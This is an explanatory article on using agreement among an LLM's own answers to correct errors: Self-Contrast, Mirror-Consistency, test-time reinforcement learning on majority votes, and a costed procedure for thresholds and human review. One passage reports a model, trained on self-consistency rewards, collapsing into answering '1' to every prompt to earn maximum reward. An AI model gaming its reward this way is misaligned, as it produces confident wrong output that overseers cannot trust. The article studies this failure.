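Asking a model to review its own answer is an unreliable way to correct it. In *Self-Contrast*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 on the school math problems in GSM8K. The reviews corrected 48 wrong answers, left 269 wrong and made 52 right answers wrong. When the model reviewed the same answer several times, it often stated that the answer was right or gave a different criticism each time. They reasoned that a model might be better at spotting the difference between two answers than at judging one.

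Self-Contrast is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how a model can use disagreement to revise an answer. In one example, the model has to translate a Chinese sentence that literally means that a plan was executed by firing squad.

1. The model writes several prompts for the task, each with a different role or approach. It decides how many to write, usually four.
2. It answers each prompt. A prompt for a literal translation produces "This plan was shot to death", and one for a freer translation produces "This plan was axed".
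3. Software groups similar answers and keeps one from each group. The model then compares these in pairs and explains where and why they differ. Here, the main difference is the verb.
4. The model turns the differences into a checklist. In this case, it should look for metaphors and make sure that the translation sounds natural in English.
5. It revises the answers with the help of the checklist until they agree.

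On GSM8K, Self-Contrast raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.6% to 84.4% with about eight calls per question. A plurality vote over eight samples scored 83.5%, so voting without any revision achieved most of the gain. Across five models and two sets of school problems, Self-Contrast beat the vote by an average of 1.8 points, though it did slightly worse with the smallest model. This average may overstate its advantage, because Zhang and colleagues drew all samples at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves little variation among the answers being voted on, and because calls that compare several solutions use more tokens than ordinary ones.

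Comparing wrong answers helps more when their errors differ. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 200 questions, giving it solutions they knew to be right or wrong. The model answered 70.1% of the questions correctly after reviewing one wrong solution, 70.9% after comparing two wrong solutions with similar errors, and 75.5% after comparing two with different errors. It answered 83.6% correctly after comparing a right solution with a wrong one.

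*Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the minority answers that a vote ignores. The model answers a question repeatedly, and software compares each new answer with the most common one so far. If they differ, the model considers why and adds a suggestion to a checklist, which becomes part of the next prompt. After ten answers, the most common one becomes the final answer. This takes up to 19 calls, which cannot run in parallel because each prompt depends on earlier answers.

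Mirror-Consistency was more accurate than a vote over 20 ordinary samples in 11 of 16 combinations of model and question set, equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. The average gain was only about 0.8 points. Mirror-Consistency improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, more clearly. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the average gap between the agreement share and the actual accuracy fell from 8 percentage points to 4. The agreement share was therefore a better estimate of accuracy, but not necessarily better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

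Later evidence gives little reason to have the model revise its answers rather than sample new ones and take a vote, since no method in *Sample More, Reflect Less* beat repeated sampling with the same amount of compute.

Revision can also hide an error by removing the disagreement that would have revealed it. The last step of Self-Contrast instructs the model to make its answers agree. If the first answers to the cycling problem are 40, 40 and 25, the model may change 25 to 40. The agreement share then rises from 0.67 to 1, but 40 is still wrong, and anyone who sees only the revised answers has no reason to doubt it. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Self-Contrast left 186 answers wrong, compared with 269 after ordinary review. But if the model followed its instructions, its revised answers all agreed in each of those 186 cases. Repairing incoherent probabilities carries the same risk. Software should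 therefore keep the original answers and measure agreement on those.

### Consulting something outside the model

Many answers are much easier to check than to find, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* One of their examples is integration. Suppose nine samples give x sin x − cos x as the integral of x cos x, and one gives x sin x + cos x. The slope of the right answer must equal x cos x everywhere, so at x = 1 it must be 0.54. Software can calculate that the slope there is 2.22 for the majority's answer and 0.54 for the other. One point is enough to reject the majority's answer, and a few more would make it very unlikely that the other is wrong.

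Similar checks include running a program on trusted tests and submitting a proof to Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The model's confidence does not make these checks less reliable. They can still check the wrong thing, since a proof may be valid for a formal statement that does not match the original problem.

When answers to a factual question disagree, the disagreement shows what to look up. In the film example, you only need to check which film the question meant, not the whole chain of reasoning. Having software or a person compare the answers with the source is safer than leaving the decision to the model, which kept most of its wrong answers in the medical tests described earlier.

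Sometimes the model's answers differ because the question is ambiguous, and only the person who asked can resolve that. For example, if half of a model's programs for finding a median return the average of the middle two values and half return the lower one, the user can say which they want. Other disagreements need an expert, who should see the competing answers and the point where they diverge. Mehta warns that abstention may affect some groups more than others, such as people who write in less common languages. These people would then wait longer for an answer, so coverage should be measured separately for each group.

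### Rewarding agreement in training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually comes from an answer key. *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a vote instead. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. It then trains on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for those that match the label and 0 for the rest. The updated model answers and votes again in the next round. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers.

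Training on agreement between answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, although accuracy fell slightly on GPQA Diamond. Some of the gain may have had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium ones, and its responses to the easiest averaged 2,339 tokens out of a maximum of 3,072. After training, it solved 71% of the easiest problems, with responses averaging 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on harder ones probably has trouble finishing or formatting its answers, and the training seems to have corrected that.

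Training helped even though many of the labels were wrong. At the start of training on the AIME, the vote gave the right label for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the model answers the cycling problem ten times, giving 40 three times, the correct 25 once and six other numbers once each. The label is 40, so the six other numbers correctly get a reward of 0. The remaining four rewards are wrong because they reward 40 and not 25, so training still makes the wrong answer more likely. The share of correct rewards therefore makes the training signal look better than it is. *TRUER* (2026) likewise warns that rewarding a wrong consensus may reinforce the model's errors.

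He and colleagues work out where this process leads. The training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for changing the model, where the number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the winning answer has a probability of p, and training on that label ran to completion, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

A full update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). Real updates raise the odds by less, but each round starts from the higher probability the last one produced. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital 45% of the time and Canberra 40%, Sydney wins every vote, and each round doubles its odds. After five rounds, the model names Sydney 96% of the time and Canberra 3%. If Canberra had started at 45% and won every vote, the same training would have raised the model's accuracy to 96%.

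The calculation treats each question separately, but training on one question can change the answers to others. He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not it was right. But in a second experiment, training on problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong led the model to solve two other problems it had got wrong before. This transfer may help explain why single answers after TTRL were more accurate than votes by the original model.

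Longer training can destroy these gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers. At first, the model improved about as fast as it did when trained with an answer key. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with some random text and the final answer 1, even when asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, where the right answer is 8. These answers earned the maximum reward because they all matched.

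The collapse did not occur when Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems from one year's AIME. They suggest the model quickly settled on an answer to each problem and then had nothing left to learn. On larger sets, He and colleagues found that adjusting the training settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and *M-GRPO* (2025) reports the same effect from drawing more samples per question.

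Average accuracy can also hide declines on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked three small models' performance on each problem during training. They classified 0.7% of problems as newly learned and 21.6% as degraded. Almost all the declines were in the weaker models. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The figure for Llama is hard to reconcile with its average accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Many of the declines must have been small, or they happened after accuracy was measured.

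Early in training, the winning answer to a problem often changed from one step to the next. On MATH-500, 41% of Llama's samples on the problems at risk were correct during this period, compared with 3% once the winning answers stopped changing. A fall in the number of changes could therefore be a sign that right answers are disappearing, and detecting it doesn't require an answer key. However, the winning answer also stops changing when the model settles on the right one.

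In the worst case, training can remove disagreement while leaving the answers wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 2025 AIME, where almost all its majority-vote answers were wrong from the start. The share of answers that agreed rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero, so agreement was no longer any guide to correctness.

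Some remedies change how much a vote counts. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives some weight to every answer and less weight to questions with low agreement, while *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the most common answer only when the consensus is strong. Both protect against weak majorities, but a strong majority can be wrong too. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds another view of the data to the training signal, and *TRUER* looks for answers with support in both the original question and a reworded version.

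When a model strongly prefers a wrong answer, its output generally shows no sign of the error, so Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting it requires outside information. Shafayat and colleagues needed an answer key for only 1% of their problems to find the best point to stop training. Training on labels from the original model, or on only the easiest third of the problems, also prevented the collapse throughout their training runs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers during training, so a popular wrong answer can lose its reward.

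### A worked procedure for one question

Suppose a company uses GPT-5 to answer questions from its documents and will tolerate errors in up to 15% of the answers that go out without review. Mehta's results for GPT-5 with five runs per question provide realistic figures.

| Rule for answering | Accuracy of the answers given | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All five runs agree | 90.2% | 48.1% |
| At least four agree | 86.9% | 62.3% |
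| At least three agree | 84.1% | 75.3% |

The company first chooses a threshold by running the agent five times on each of 400 typical questions with known answers. If the results match the table, all five runs agree on 192 questions and are wrong on 19 of them, or 10%. At least four agree on 249 questions and are wrong on 33, or 13%. Both rates are below 15%, but they could be low by luck. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is below about 14% when all five agree and 17% when at least four do, so only the five-run rule is safe enough. The company should test the strictest rule first and stop at the first failure, because trying many rules and keeping any that pass would make it more likely that a rule passes by luck.

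Now a user asks where the director of a certain film was born.

1. The software runs the agent up to five times in separate calls. Some calls can use a reworded question or another viewpoint, as long as the company used the same mix to set the threshold.
2. It compares the answers and ignores differences in spelling. If all five agree, the user gets the answer. If two differ, the software can stop early, since the runs can no longer be unanimous.
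3. Suppose that the first three runs say Lyon and the fourth says Paris. The software withholds the answer and finds the first step at which the runs diverged. Here, they opened pages about two films with the same title.
4. It checks this point against the question. If the user mentioned the year of release, that identifies the film, and the answer comes from the right page.
5. If the film is still unclear, the software asks the user which one they meant. A question that the user cannot settle goes to an employee, together with both answers and both pages.

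Mehta puts the cost of three runs at 3 to 15 cents, or 1 to 5 cents per run. The 2,000 runs needed to set the threshold therefore cost $20 to $100, not counting the work of finding the right answers. After that, each question costs at most 5 to 25 cents in model use.

Employees' time costs more than running the model. If an employee takes three minutes per question at $40 an hour, each review costs $2. Reviewing the 52% of questions whose answers are withheld would add an average of $1.04 per question asked. If looking up the disputed point or asking the user settles half of these, the average review cost falls to 52 cents. A better way to resolve disagreements could therefore save more than switching to a cheaper model.

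For about five in every 100 questions, all five runs will still agree on a wrong answer, and those questions won't go through steps 3 to 5. The company can have an employee check one in 20 of the unanimous answers, which adds about 5 cents per question. The company needs to set the threshold again if the error rate rises or if it changes the model or the prompts.
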